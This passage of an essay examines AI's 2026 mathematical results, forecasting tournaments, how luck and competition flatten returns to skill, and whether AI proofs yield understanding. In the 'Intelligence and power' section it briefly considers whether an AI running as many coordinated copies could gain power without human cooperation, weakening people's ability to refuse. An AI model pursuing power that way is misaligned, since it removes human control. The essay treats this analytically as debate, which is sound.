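Most of the October results also came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). By contrast, OpenAI put thousands of agents on Navier–Stokes, according to *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* (Conover, 2026). The company had failed to solve any Millennium problem in August, when Brown remarked that it had not spent much on each attempt and could spend far more. By September it had spent far more, but it had probably also switched to a newer model, so nobody outside the company can say which change mattered more. The theorem about the strip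 of zeros did not come from the standard procedure either, and probably took much more computing than the average result.

The statistician Nate Silver, whom thezvi quotes, asked what human mathematicians would have achieved with the same money. If each of the 4,000 attempts in October cost between $100 and $1,000, the total was $400,000 to $4 million, enough to pay one mathematician $100,000 a year for 4 to 40 years. No mathematician could make progress on 372 open problems spread across most areas of mathematics in that time. thezvi doubts that extra money would make human mathematicians much more productive in the short term, because good ones are few, already work hard on proofs and take years to train.

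A better test of skill is to give different models the same problems, and the August results allow a few such comparisons. In 2016, Henry Yuen proved a weak form of one of the ten theorems, which is about playing many copies of a quantum game at once. About a month before OpenAI's announcement, he tried GPT-5.5 on the stronger form, and it made little progress. OpenAI's newer model, Astra, then proved it. After the announcement, Alpöge gave all ten problems to Fable with a generic prompt and no internet access, and within a day it solved five, including Yuen's.

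The critic Gary Marcus concluded that OpenAI should have had a control group, and thezvi agrees that it should at least have tried its previous model with a similar budget. Fable was an older model and already public, so at least half of the breakthroughs were within reach before anyone asked for them. Five out of ten may understate Fable's ability relative to Astra. The ten problems were chosen because Astra had solved them, so an equally skilled model with different strengths would be expected to do worse on them. However, Alpöge knew that AI could solve each problem, which made it worth persisting.

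First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, avoids this bias by choosing the problems before any model has tried them. For its first round, the organisers took ten lemmas from their own unpublished papers. OpenAI's model seemed to prove five and Google DeepMind's agent six, and each proved several that the other did not. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026) repeated the exercise in June with ten new problems and published referee reports on the AI-written proofs. Epoch AI, a research group, has a similar test with 50 problems that nobody had solved. It sorts them by importance, because a count that treats all results alike can mislead (*About FrontierMath*, 2026). By August AI had solved three of the 50, mostly less interesting ones. Epoch AI counts a problem only if the core ideas clearly came from AI, so it excluded one solution whose authors could not separate their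 own ideas from the model's.

Results also depend on how people use the models. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problems seem easier. Price then had a fresh copy of the model check each solution, and repeated this until no faults appeared. Both techniques raise the success rate without changing the model, so some of the progress in 2026 must have come from people learning to use skill that the models already had.

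### Strong and weak fields

Early in 2026 AI was much better at some kinds of mathematics than at others. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Epoch AI in an interview that he thought the models were strong in optimisation and better than he was at proving inequalities, but "just not that good" at algebraic geometry and number theory. In those fields they mostly looked for something similar in the literature and added one or two steps. Litt suggested that companies had more training data for some subjects, and that models do best where they can explore a problem by writing code. A program can search for numbers that violate an inequality, but is little help with many of the objects in algebraic geometry.

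Litt's ranking of the fields did not last. Some of the most important results of the autumn came from number theory, including the Riemann hypothesis and the Cohen–Lenstra case. The best-known result in algebraic geometry, the Jacobian counterexample, fits his account better, since anyone can check it by calculation. He had also warned against reading much into the pattern, because there were only three or four strong models and their strengths might be accidental. He thought the main obstacle was that models could not yet do work that would take a person six months, and he expected good research to follow once they could.

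Other judgements from 2026 became outdated even faster. In June, *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* (Howlett, 2026) reported new results that cast doubt on AI's promise for fluid equations. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came three months later. In July, Kevin Buzzard told Roytburg that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof, because models tend to fill gaps with plausible words. The October proof about the strip of zeros is 199 pages long and has a Lean version.

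In August, Schneier (2026) argued in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* that AI's advances were either counterexamples or new uses of known techniques. Counterexamples made up only 21 per cent of the October results, although they had seemed to be AI's speciality after the disproofs of May and July. djbinder found that they made up about a fifth of AI solutions to the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human solutions over the previous decade.

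The point about known techniques is harder to test, because most new methods combine old ones. According to Leech and colleagues, the paper on the strip of zeros introduces a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Roman Sauer, a mathematician who wrote to Proofs and Prompts, recognised one of his own favourite tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". A model that has read the literature of every field can make such connections more easily than a specialist can, which may help explain why AI solved so many problems that people had found hard.

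Even within one field, AI's successes are uneven. Xiaolei Wu, who works on infinite groups, found that the October release covered almost all the major open problems in his area, including one he had tried many times with the public version of ChatGPT without success. But the Whitehead conjecture, another well-known problem on his mental list, was still open. Nobody has shown what the problems that remain open have in common.

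Posing good problems may be a more lasting weakness for AI. Buzzard said in July that the questions machines come up with are boring, obviously true or obviously false. We cannot tell from counts of solved problems whether this has changed, because people chose those problems.

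## How chance and opponents flatten the returns to skill

A correct proof stays correct whether its author was skilled or lucky, and no rival can make it false. In most other fields, results depend partly on chance and partly on what competitors do. Either can flatten the returns to skill, but doesn't always.

### Skill and luck

Suppose a person's result in one trial is the sum of skill and luck, S + L. Skill differs between people but stays the same from trial to trial, while luck varies at random around zero. Over n independent trials, good and bad luck partly cancel out, and the variance of a person's average luck falls to Var(L)/n. (Variance measures how spread out a quantity is, and equals the square of the standard deviation.) The share of the variation in people's average results that comes from skill is therefore

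Var(S) / (Var(S) + Var(L)/n)

If luck's standard deviation is three times that of skill, its variance is nine times as large, and the share is 1/(1 + 9/n). The last column below gives the chance that someone does better than a rival one standard deviation less skilled, assuming that luck follows a bell curve.

| Trials | Share of variation due to skill | Chance that the more skilled person does better |
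|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 per cent | 59 per cent |
| 9 | 50 per cent | 76 per cent |
| 81 | 90 per cent | 98 per cent |

Noisy fields therefore reward skill reliably only over many trials. A professional poker player plays many thousands of hands, so skill shows, but a founder may start only two or three companies. Extra trials also help less if they depend on the same chance events. An investor who makes 81 bets that all depend on the price of oil has made something closer to one bet.

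In this model, one more unit of skill adds one unit to the average result, however large the variance of luck. Luck flattens the returns to skill only when they are measured by rank, because the better competitor wins less often. Luck also makes skill harder to acquire, since people improve by noticing what worked, and after a single trial a good decision may well look worse than a bad one.

Mathematicians also need luck, such as picking a problem that happens to suit the methods they know. But because they can check a proof, they can keep the one lucky attempt in a thousand and discard the rest. An investor who makes one good trade in a thousand still bears the results of the other 999.

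### The limits of prediction

Chance also limits how much anyone can know in advance. The usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the Brier score, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) defines as the average of (o − p)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

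If the true chance of an event is q, a forecast of p has an expected score of

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster can reduce the second term to zero by saying exactly q. The first term, the irreducible error, remains however good the forecaster is. If an event has a true chance of 60 per cent, a forecaster who knows that chance scores 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 for saying 50 per cent. If the true chance is 95 per cent, a forecaster who knows it scores about 0.05. How much skill can improve the score therefore depends heavily on the questions.

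Even a tiny gain in accuracy can be worth a lot of money. Suppose a betting market charges 50 cents for a contract that pays $1 if an event happens. Someone who knows that the true chance is 60 per cent makes an average profit of 10 cents, or 20 per cent of the stake. They have a 40 per cent chance of losing each bet, but after 101 independent bets they have about a 98 per cent chance of being ahead. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander expects AI's superiority at prediction to show up as "crazy profits on prediction markets". A long run of modest wins would be much stronger evidence of that superiority than a few large ones.

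The "true chance" of an event depends on what a forecaster could find out. A candidate may seem to have a 60 per cent chance of winning to someone who has read the polls, and a 90 per cent chance to someone who has interviewed every voter. Some of the forecasting error that looks irreducible may only reflect ignorance, and people disagree about how much.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI can far surpass people at relatively few real-world tasks. Chess is one, because people calculate slowly. In many other areas, they think the irreducible error is high and people already perform close to the limit it sets. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans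 work in teams and have simple automated tools. They admit that the prediction is not quite precise, because it is unclear how much to allow for minor human failings such as poor calibration. When a forecaster is well calibrated, events they call 70 per cent likely, for example, happen 70 per cent of the time.

### Forecasting tournaments

The forecasting website Metaculus has tested this prediction quite directly by having a team of its best human forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots, answer the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals, where zero would mean the two teams did equally well:

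| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in the summer of 2026 was negligible. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that in the spring tournament, which had 297 scored questions, the margin of error ran from a bot deficit of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37. The bots have roughly caught up with a strong human team, but there is no sign yet that they have passed it.

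Results from ForecastBench, another test, are similar but more disputed. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding prediction records. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on prediction-market questions, which often require judgement about one-off events.

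The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses a statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer AI systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this measures AI systems that keep improving against human forecasts from a single point in time. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute also accepts that the extrapolation becomes less reliable with time and planned a new round of human forecasts for the autumn.

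Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, points out that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price on its market questions, so they can do well by copying it. None of the 527 forecasters tested by August, including the human superforecasters, had beaten that price once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The market questions may therefore show little about whether people or machines are better at improving on the market price.

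Market prices do not reflect everything that can be known, however. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that did worse than heavily traded prediction markets, but combining its forecasts with the market's gave better results than the market alone.

In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that he used to think AI was far behind because forecasting depended on judgement acquired from living in the world. He now thinks people often use judgement as a substitute for research they don't have time to do, whereas an AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, a system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. De Neufville works with the company that makes this system, but his explanation shows that speed matters in forecasting because it determines how much a forecaster can read before answering. Narayanan and Kapoor miss this when they argue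 that speed is irrelevant to most tasks because few require fast reactions or long calculations.

### Is there a ceiling?

If AI forecasts only about as well as people do, both may be close to the limit, or AI may be passing through the human level on its way up. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander discusses a 2010 study by Daniel Reeves and colleagues in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 per cent for sports results and 6 per cent for film takings. Reeves infers that there may be little left to gain.

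Alexander replies that sport is a special case. Leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, because nobody would watch a contest with a predictable winner. In the sports study, the markets' Brier score was 0.04 better than saying 50 per cent every time. On Metaculus, where most questions are geopolitical, the professionals' score was 0.13 better. So skill can improve forecasts much more in geopolitics than in sport.

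Always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25, so these figures imply that the professionals scored about 0.12. A forecaster with perfect foresight would score 0, an improvement of only 0.12, which is less than the professionals have already gained over someone who knows nothing. Some of that 0.12 must be beyond any forecaster's skill, though nobody knows how much.

Alexander uses rough analogies with past improvements to estimate how well the best possible AI would do. If a good prediction market put an event at 50 per cent and the event was going to happen, the AI would on average say between 54 and 62 per cent. For a well-calibrated forecaster, that would cut the Brier score on such questions from 0.25 to between 0.23 and 0.19. The gain in accuracy would be modest but, as the betting example shows, valuable. Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best people at about 70 per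 cent.

Some current forecasting errors look avoidable. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year, and OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes in September. This case proves little by itself, because events correctly given a 5 per cent chance still happen one time in twenty. But errors in the same direction every year are not random, and a better forecaster could correct for them.

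AI may also have more room to improve on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Alexander says that AI systems did significantly worse on these about a year earlier. Decisions depend on such questions, but tournaments seldom include them.

AI has not meaningfully outperformed trained teams, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far. Their explanation, that people are already near the limit, has weaker support. If it were right, nobody should be able to forecast much better than the professionals, yet Alexander estimates that the best human team, Samotsvety, already does somewhat better.

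### What opponents change

The bettor who knows that the true chance is 60 per cent makes money only because other traders do not. Once they find out, the price rises to 60 cents and the profit disappears, although the bettor is as skilled as before.

Chess ratings show this more exactly. In the Elo system, a player whose rating is D points higher than the opponent's has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

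where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 76 per cent, and a lead of 400 gives 91 per cent. These are steep returns in rank. But if both players improve by 200 points, D stays the same and so does the expected score.

If one side has skill s, the other has skill r, and the result is f(s − r), either side can gain a lot by improving alone, but neither gains if both improve equally. A lawyer with a better AI system might win more cases until the opposing lawyers buy it too. All their arguments would then be better, which may help the judge, but each lawyer would win the same share of cases as before any of them had it.

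Chess also shows that fields with opponents aren't always hard for AI to learn. As Narayanan and Kapoor mention, AlphaZero learned to play better than any human from little more than the rules, by playing against itself. A copy of the program is always an opponent of the right strength to learn from. The rules also determine the winner exactly and immediately, as Lean does the validity of a proof. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice, but they took more than two decades to develop because mistakes on real roads are dangerous.

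Returns to skill in chess also continued beyond the human level. According to Alexander, when a computer first beat the world champion in 1997, a one-pawn handicap would have given the human the advantage again. The best programs can now give up the equivalent of about 2.4 pawns. Top players could not tell from their games against one another how far they were from perfect play. Alexander bases his highest estimate for forecasting on this comparison, but the comparison is loose because chess has no dice and both players can see the whole board.

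Narayanan and Kapoor's other prediction is that AI will not do much better than people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. The target is also a kind of opponent, with good reason to resist. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the target has little at stake in existing tests, which involve acts such as stating a belief or giving a £20 bonus to charity. Success in those tests is therefore weak evidence about persuasion when the stakes are high.

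### Measuring luck in games

A weaker player may beat a stronger one through luck or because the two are close in ability. Jerdee and Newman (2023) tried to separate these explanations in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*. Their model has one parameter for luck, which allows even a very weak competitor to win sometimes, and another for the depth of competition, which is roughly the number of distinct levels of ability between the bottom and the top.

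They fitted the model to records of many games, sports, and human and animal hierarchies. Sports and games were shallow, with few levels, and most showed little sign of luck beyond the upsets that shallow contests already produce. Social hierarchies were deep, with many levels, but even a competitor far down the order often had some chance of winning.

Shallow competition may reflect who takes part as much as the game itself. A league selects strong teams and often tries to keep them equal, so its results cannot show how a much better or much worse team would do. Extra skill could therefore still be valuable in sports and games. Someone far above the current best might win almost every time, as computers now do against people at chess.

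### Intelligence and power

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026) that the most intelligent people do not run the world. They would if intelligence brought power as reliably as a higher rating brings victory at chess. Patel once defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. He came to think that this defines power, and that by this standard Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill at abstract reasoning, the most powerful people are plainly not the most intelligent.

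Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy have misled people because they are designed to reward strategic reasoning and little else, whereas power in the real world comes mostly from the authority and trust that make large numbers of people cooperate. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate. Authority is a complement to intelligence, and greater intelligence does not automatically bring authority.

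Part of this argument has the same weakness as the one from the Swedish plateau among top earners. Very intelligent people are so rare that they could be a minority of rulers even if intelligence greatly improved a person's chances of ruling. Looking at who holds power therefore shows that intelligence is not enough, but not that it helps little.

Patel accepts that intelligence matters. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who finds that IQ correlates only modestly with income among individuals but strongly with prosperity among nations. Patel explains the difference by arguing that intelligent people benefit those around them. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. The national correlation is weak evidence for this explanation, because wealth also pays for the schools and health care that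 raise test scores. Trevithick is a better example, because his work was valuable to others but earned him almost nothing. Patel therefore expects automated companies to beat everyone else through ordinary competition, rather than a single AI to outwit humanity.

A commenter on Patel's essay objects that human societies divide these abilities between people, so a physicist may understand little about politics and a president may not know what physics makes possible. An AI could combine both kinds of understanding and run as thousands of nearly identical copies with the same goals. *Intelligence as privilege escalation* likewise accepts that charisma is mostly a product of the brain and so part of intelligence, but it agrees with Patel that what makes an individual powerful differs from what makes a species powerful.

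The disagreement is about whether an AI would need human cooperation. If it depends on people for authority, equipment and labour, they can refuse, and extra intelligence helps only as far as it persuades them. Human trust would matter much less if copies of the AI and the machines they control could do the work instead. The history of human rulers cannot settle this, because every one of them depended on other people.

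### Competition among mathematicians

Mathematicians have no opponent when they try to prove a theorem, but they compete with one another for posts, journal space and attention. The collapse of the Soviet Union showed how much this competition matters. For decades, Soviet and American mathematicians had worked largely apart and specialised in different fields. Then more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. They published an average of 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, compared with 7 for the Americans already there.

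George Borjas and Kirk Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, measured how the Soviet collapse affected the output of 29,392 American mathematicians. They calculated how closely the fields of each person's earlier papers matched those of Soviet mathematicians. They then compared how output changed after 1992 among people with more and less overlap, adjusting for each person's usual productivity and career length.

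A mathematician whose fields matched perfectly lost about 0.13 papers a year relative to one whose fields were unrelated. Over 17 years this comes to 2.2 papers, about a third of the average output. But few people had a near-perfect match. Among the ten most prolific Americans the highest correlation was 0.63, which would imply a loss of about 1.4 papers. Borjas and Doran also tried two other measures of overlap, and with one of them the fall in papers was statistically uncertain. The fall in citations was clear on all three measures.

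The Soviet newcomers brought both ideas and competition. Persi Diaconis, then at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might help. A Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, knew of relevant work, and Diaconis expected them to solve it together. The share of American citations that went to Soviet research roughly tripled. But universities did not create enough posts. In 1991, unemployment among new American mathematics PhDs reached 12 per cent, and the American Mathematical Society named highly qualified immigrants as a leading cause. Americans in the affected fields also became more likely to move to lower-ranked institutions or stop publishing, and less likely to write an outstanding paper.

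The émigrés' papers roughly replaced those the Americans no longer wrote, and Borjas and Doran found no evidence that total output had grown much. The extra skill may still have added something to mathematics, since the number of papers cannot rise much if the number of posts and journal pages hardly changes, even if the papers get better. For an individual mathematician, the arrival of abler rivals can cancel the reward for skill much as a stronger opponent does in chess, but everyone can still use the theorems those rivals prove.

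## How proved results accumulate, and what a proof does not show

Anyone can use a theorem that someone else has proved, so mathematicians can reach results that nobody could reach from scratch. Sanderson and Patel (2026), in *Grant Sanderson – AI and the future of math*, give the example of Fermat's Last Theorem. Its proof connects two large bodies of theory, about elliptic curves and modular forms, and both had to exist before anyone could ask whether they were related.

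An exact check can ensure earlier results are right. It does much less to help later mathematicians understand them, and it cannot show which results were worth having.

### Libraries of checked results

In ordinary mathematics, someone who cites a theorem has to trust its author and referees. In a formal library, they only have to read the statement and trust the checker. *Growing mathlib* describes how a mathematician imports the definitions and theorems they need, proves a new theorem and shares the code for others to use in their own proofs. *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* explains that people can break a problem into small pieces, solve them separately and reassemble them, confident that every piece is correct. The contributors don't need to know one another, and some may be machines.

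Rechecking the whole library takes little computing time. The Lean kernel arena's *Test "mathlib"* contains all of Mathlib, exported as a 5.9-gigabyte file with 112 million lines. Several checkers accept all of it, and the fastest takes 63 seconds.

In its ordinary form, Mathlib has nearly two million lines, according to Lean's website. An undated count in the Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* gives 107,386 definitions and 220,675 theorems by 588 contributors. Hales's 2026 figures are nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 700 contributors, so if both counts used the same method, the number of theorems grew by about a third between them. Other figures suggest that methods differ. In November 2025, Zhang (2025) reported in *Evolving of Mathlib* having seen a count of about 130,000 theorems some six months earlier and then hearing that there were more than 200,000. Mathlib is growing fast,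 but the exact rate depends on what counts as a theorem.

Even so, Mathlib is small compared with what AI now writes. The first formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis was roughly eight times as long as the entire library.

### How an error spreads

AI systems have also begun to build on one another's results. OpenAI's October proof about whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other proofs from the same release.

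A sign error made OpenAI withdraw three papers from the same release. It invalidated an argument in one of them and, as Retraction Watch reports, a construction that the other two used. OpenAI withdrew them before much else could depend on them, but errors that go unnoticed for longer do more damage. If two later papers rely directly on each paper, and nobody spots the mistake for five generations, 62 later papers depend on the flawed one (2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32).

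Lean's kernel would have rejected the faulty argument, but misunderstandings can spread through a formal library in the same way. A statement that involves one of Mathlib's artificial values, such as 0 for 1/0, may not mean what its author intended. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, cites Loeffler and Stoll's work on the zeta function. They discovered midway through the project that a statement Lean had accepted was not the theorem they had meant to prove. Every proof was valid, but anyone who had relied on the statement without reading it closely would have misunderstood what had been proved.

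### Whether others can build on AI proofs

A correct proof may still be hard to reuse. Barlark's *AI Writes Math Proofs Twenty Times Longer Than Humans Do* (2026), an AI-written article on a news site, summarises a study of 156,127 theorems in Mathlib. The researchers measured "compression debt", which is high when an author writes a proof out in full instead of splitting it into named lemmas (smaller theorems) that later work can use. They compared 192 main theorems proved by OpenAI's agents with the main theorems of 51 human-led projects. For statements of similar length, the agents' proofs were about twenty times as long and had far more compression debt.

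Both people and AI agents were less likely to build on theorems with high compression debt. The agents therefore tend not to use the kind of proof they write. Routine upkeep seems unlikely to close the gap, because review and maintenance shortened human proofs by only a few per cent over several years.

But a statement's length is a poor guide to its difficulty, and if the agents' theorems were harder, that would explain part of the difference. Human upkeep is also weak evidence of how fast AI can tidy a proof on request. The rewritten Riemann proof, less than one two-hundredth as long as the original, took only five days to appear. Few proofs will attract that much effort, though, and a shorter proof does not necessarily have more reusable parts.

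### Lagrange, Abel and Galois

Accumulation also depends on finding the right concepts, which a proof checker cannot identify. Sanderson, who makes mathematical videos as 3Blue1Brown, discusses the example of group theory with Patel. The value of group theory, the study of symmetry, took about a century to become clear.

Schools teach a formula for solving equations whose highest power is x². In the sixteenth century, Italian mathematicians found formulas for equations with x³ and x⁴. The next question was whether a formula existed for equations with x⁵, called quintics. Around 1770, Joseph-Louis Lagrange noticed that the known methods depended on what happens to certain expressions when the solutions are swapped.

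Suppose an equation of degree four has the solutions a, b, c and d. Their sum is the same in any order, but (a + b)(c + d) can take three different values when the solutions are reordered. If the solutions are 1, 2, 3 and 4, these values are 21, 24 and 25. The three values are the solutions of an equation of degree three, which people already knew how to solve. To solve equations of degree five in the same way, Lagrange needed an expression in five unknowns that takes only three or four values across all 120 orders, but no such expression exists.

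Lagrange had found a promising way to think about the problem but had not solved it. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel, who had read Lagrange, proved that there is no general formula for the quintic. Évariste Galois, another of Lagrange's readers, studied the symmetries among an equation's solutions. His theory gives a test for whether a particular equation can be solved using only arithmetic and roots. For example, the fifth root of 2 solves x⁵ = 2, but nobody can write any solution of x⁵ − x − 1 = 0 this way.

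Galois's manuscripts were incomplete and hard to follow, and the French Academy of Sciences turned him down. He died in a duel in 1832, aged 20. Joseph Liouville published Galois's papers in 1846, and Camille Jordan gave the theory roughly its modern form in 1870. In the 1960s, the physicist Murray Gell-Mann used group theory to predict the existence of quarks, the particles that make up protons.

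An exact check would have accepted a complete version of Abel's proof and rejected Galois's unfinished argument. It could not have assessed Lagrange's insight, because there was no theorem to check. Patel concludes that the "verification loop" for a new concept can last a hundred years, far too long for training an AI model.

The delay need not always be so long. Galois wrote unclearly and died young, and Liouville saw promise in his notes long before physicists had a use for them. Sanderson points out that people could tell quickly that Einstein's general relativity was a good theory. The history of group theory shows that experts can overlook a very good concept for decades, but because group theory is a famous success, we can't learn from it how many other ideas looked just as promising and led nowhere.

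### Theorems as a proxy for understanding

William Thurston, who won a Fields Medal in 1982, objected to measuring progress by the number of theorems. In a 1994 essay that Collas quotes, he writes, "What we are producing is human understanding," and compares counting theorems to printing out the first 10,000 primes.

Thurston had seen correct results slow a field down. As a graduate student he quickly proved several dramatic theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another to avoid the subject because he was "cleaning it out". He thought many interesting questions remained, but newcomers found his papers hard to read, and people doubted there was any credit left to earn. In his later work he focused on explaining definitions and ways of thinking, and he held back proofs so that others could find their own.

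Bessis describes a similar problem with credit. On the last slide of a conference talk, he announced what he considers his best theorem, hoping someone would develop it. He now thinks that claiming the result removed any incentive for others to write it up. His second-best theorem was easy to prove, but it was hard to sense that something like it should be true and to find definitions that made it easy to state.

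In Bessis's view, theorems have served as a proxy for this conceptual work. Mathematicians get little credit for definitions or explanations, but anyone who solved a famous conjecture had usually found a new way of thinking, so rewarding theorems also rewarded understanding. Theorems are no longer a good proxy if AI can prove conjectures without giving anyone a new way of thinking.

Collas makes a similar argument about refereeing. Referees look for errors, but reading and questioning a paper is also how a field absorbs it. A proof-checking kernel can take over the search for errors, but not the work of absorbing the paper.

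The proxy was already imperfect before AI. Sanderson mentions an essay by the mathematician Timothy Chow on forcing, a technique used to show that the usual axioms cannot settle a famous question about the sizes of infinite sets. Mathematicians had long accepted the proof, but Chow called explaining it clearly an unsolved expository problem.

Mathematicians may stop sharing ideas, as Tao fears, if credit still comes from theorems while AI makes them easy to prove. Auffinger (2026), in *Open problems, open mathematics*, suspects that mathematicians have shared ideas freely partly because turning even a full outline into a proof took so much work. Colleagues have told him that they will stop posting preprints, and he has begun advising his students to be careful about sharing unfinished work. He suggests learning from biology, where the Human Genome Project adopted rules for the rapid public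 release of data.

Some mathematicians are already trying to reward understanding directly. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how students at the California Institute of Technology planned a contest in which 100 teams would use AI to attack open problems. About 2,000 mathematicians signed a letter against it. After talks, the organisers decided to look for new proofs of old results instead. One candidate is a 1963 proof of more than 250 pages that fills an entire journal issue.

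### Whether AI can explain its proofs

AI might supply the understanding as well as the theorems. Sanderson used to expect mathematicians to take up explaining what AI had proved. He now thinks AI will probably explain it better than most people could, because the same ability may produce both new ideas and clear explanations. Einstein and Claude Shannon, for example, wrote unusually clear papers. Such examples are weak evidence about AI, and the conversation later includes an argument that good writing requires an awareness of the reader's mind that AI still lacks.

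Some AI proofs are already easy for experts to follow. Sanderson describes one about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers where no number divides another. Its central idea was to study these sets with a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the current position. An expert who heard this idea could work out much of the rest of the proof.

The First Proof project provides more systematic evidence, with experts refereeing AI solutions to research problems for both correctness and exposition. Collas reports that AI solved seven of the ten problems to a publishable standard, with computing costs of $10 to $1,000 each. This shows that AI can write proofs that specialists find acceptable, though ten problems are a small sample and a publishable paper may still give little insight.

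Mathematicians also use AI to learn. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) writes that he regularly asks language models to explain unfamiliar mathematics. When a model offers him a promising argument, he asks two or three others to look for errors in it, then reads it critically himself. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) hopes that research on how programmers understand code will help people understand proofs, since a Lean proof can be treated as a program.

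Other evidence points to a backlog. Within four days of OpenAI's August release of ten proofs, someone asked on MathOverflow, a question site for mathematicians, what the key new ideas in one of them were. Collas complains that the papers name nobody readers can question or invite to a seminar. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that mathematicians advising OpenAI called the October proofs "the beginning, not the completion".

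A proof's structure partly determines how hard it is to explain. Before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, Sanderson imagined that AI might prove it by connecting two known fields, by building a new theory, or by following a very long chain of reasoning. He expected a connection to be the easiest for people to understand. The actual proof did use a strategy from work on curves, but it was so long that even Alpöge had not mastered all of it when he released it. In *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution*, Brumfiel (2026) asks whether anyone will ever master the whole proof.

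People who study a formally verified proof at least know that it is correct. Mathematicians spent years trying to understand a claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of numbers a, b and a + b. The claimed proof used a new theory, and Sanderson thinks it is probably wrong. Formal verification doesn't explain a proof, but it can help people understand mathematics by sparing them this kind of wasted effort.

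Human understanding may still limit the pace. In *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, Panidapu describes how Terence Tao divides mathematical work into generating, verifying and digesting proofs. Tao calls digestion "subjective and human-paced". Collas agrees that a field needs time to settle on a standard account of a result, but thinks AI can help each person join the discussion sooner.

dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, estimates that AI makes its author about 50 per cent more productive at mathematics, although it often does hours of work in minutes. A 50 per cent gain means that the same work takes two thirds as long. So even if AI made some steps instantaneous, those steps would have taken only a third of the time before. This is one person's estimate, made while mostly keeping to old working habits, and dynomight expects that mathematics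 could go much faster with people still involved.

### Theories, conjectures and definitions

Returns to skill may also be steep in building theories. One good definition can be used in hundreds of theorems, so someone slightly better at finding such definitions might contribute far more. Sanderson quotes a saying that good mathematicians prove theorems, great ones make conjectures, and the greatest come up with definitions, but this is a judgement of prestige. Nobody has measured the returns to this kind of skill, and the case of Galois shows how long measuring them might take.

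Training AI to do this work is a separate problem. Programs can partly test conjectures by looking for counterexamples, and a prover can discard any that are too easy to prove. This would remove many of the obviously false and obviously true conjectures that Kevin Buzzard complained about in July, but plenty of boring ones would remain.

Sanderson suggests rewarding definitions that make explanations shorter. Developers could crudely test this by adding a definition to Mathlib and measuring how much it shortens existing proofs. However, the test would miss any value the definition has for theories nobody has developed yet. Collas raises this objection to any trained judge of mathematical taste, because an idea's value depends on whether people can build on it, which is unknown when the judge has to score it.

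AI may be able to invent mathematical concepts even without an exact way to check them. People invented group theory without one, and Patel takes this as a reason to expect that AI will eventually do similar things. AI has also learned to write proofs in prose using graders that are right fairly often but not always. New concepts would be harder to grade, since even experts can misjudge them, as they did when they rejected Galois's work.

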